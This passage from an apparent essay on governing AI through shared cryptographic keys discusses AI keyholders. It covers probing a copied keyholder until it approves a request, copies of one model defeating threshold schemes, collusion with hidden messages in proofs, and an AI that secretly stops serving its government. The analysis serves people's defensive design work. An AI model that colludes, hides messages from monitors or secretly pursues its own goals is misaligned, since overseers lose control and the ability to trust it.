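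This would preserve some valuable uses, mainly in mathematics, engineering and software testing. It would exclude strategic advice, most long programs and nearly everything that involves judgement. The results on HAWK and AES show how quickly checking becomes a burden. Anyone could test the attack on HAWK by running it for a few hours. The attack on AES is too large to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Checking ten such results a week would take about 80 people. With fewer reviewers, the keyholders would have to leave most of the work locked or approve answers that nobody had checked.

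### Keys held by AI systems

Some of the early commenters on Christiano's post considered changing the guards instead. One suggested sociopaths, because the AI could not sway them with moral arguments. Another replied that sociopaths might still be tempted by schemes for getting rich or recipes for extraordinary food, so their employer would need to be able to outbid the AI. A second AI system, trained only to judge requests, would never get bored and might have fewer desires to exploit than any human guard.

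AI keyholders would also act faster than people. Wang and colleagues point out that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin a physical action, and that a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in that time. Human approvers could at best sign a ruleset every few months or a licence every week, and trust the rules in between. AI keyholders could examine each request as it arrived, but they could also escalate a dispute before any person noticed. If one refused to sign and the other refused in response, both countries' chips might stop within a second. A compulsory delay, or a required human signature on any refusal that would stop a whole data centre, would slow such disputes.

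Anyone who copies an AI keyholder also copies any key stored in its files. The key should therefore stay in a separate security device that signs at the AI's request. Even then, a thief with a copy of the AI could try harmful requests on it in private, resetting its memory after each attempt, until it approved one, and then send that request to the original. A human official would become suspicious after repeated attempts.

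Using the same model for several keyholders makes this worse. If five copies of one model hold the keys under a 3-of-5 rule, a request that convinces one of them will probably convince at least three, so the threshold adds little protection. Discussion between copies may weaken it further. During the work on HAWK, two copies of Mythos Preview considered the idea behind the attack, and one rejected it as infeasible. They exchanged messages until both agreed that it worked. The dissenter was wrong and had good reason to change its mind, but a keyholder that gave way like this would no longer provide the refusal that shared keys are meant to allow.

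An AI keyholder might also side with the system it was meant to restrain. The two might come from the same company and have learned from the same data, or one might have learned from the other's answers. A much weaker keyholder would be like the fast filters in Ball and colleagues' work, which cannot reliably recognise a harmful request. A keyholder as capable as the system would need as much supervision. The two could also communicate unnoticed, because reading the hidden messages in the proof requires computation but no secret agreed beforehand. The proof does not address whether trained systems would do this.

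Rivals can limit the damage by giving AI keyholders only the power to refuse. Simmons's method of dividing a secret between an American and a Russian team would work here. The human keyholders would share one part of the key and the AI keyholders would share the other, so neither group could open anything alone. The humans would still have to consent even if every AI keyholder colluded with the system, and an honest AI might still refuse if the system persuaded the humans.

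Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has suggested that two AI systems that did not trust each other could jointly build a successor that both trusted. They would agree on its goals, watch each other throughout its construction, and then hand over to it whatever they controlled, so they would no longer need to share keys.

A successor of this kind could in principle solve the commitment problem that led rivals to shared keys. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the rising state could not credibly promise a permanent even split. If both sides had handed their power to a successor built to keep to the split, the rising state would have no separate power left to break it, and neither side could use a veto for blackmail.

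The two builders would have to know what their successor would do, which is a version of the certification problem that Yudkowsky considered very hard. Each could check that the other had followed the agreed training procedure by watching the training and rerunning random parts of it, but this would not show that the procedure produced the agreed goals. The builders might also have goals of their own. An AI that had secretly stopped serving its government would negotiate for what it wanted, and its government might mistake the result for a reasonable compromise with a rival. Human keyholders could still prevent the handover by refusing to unlock the chips that the successor needed. If they consented, they would give up their keys permanently, probably on the advice of the systems that had proposed the handover.
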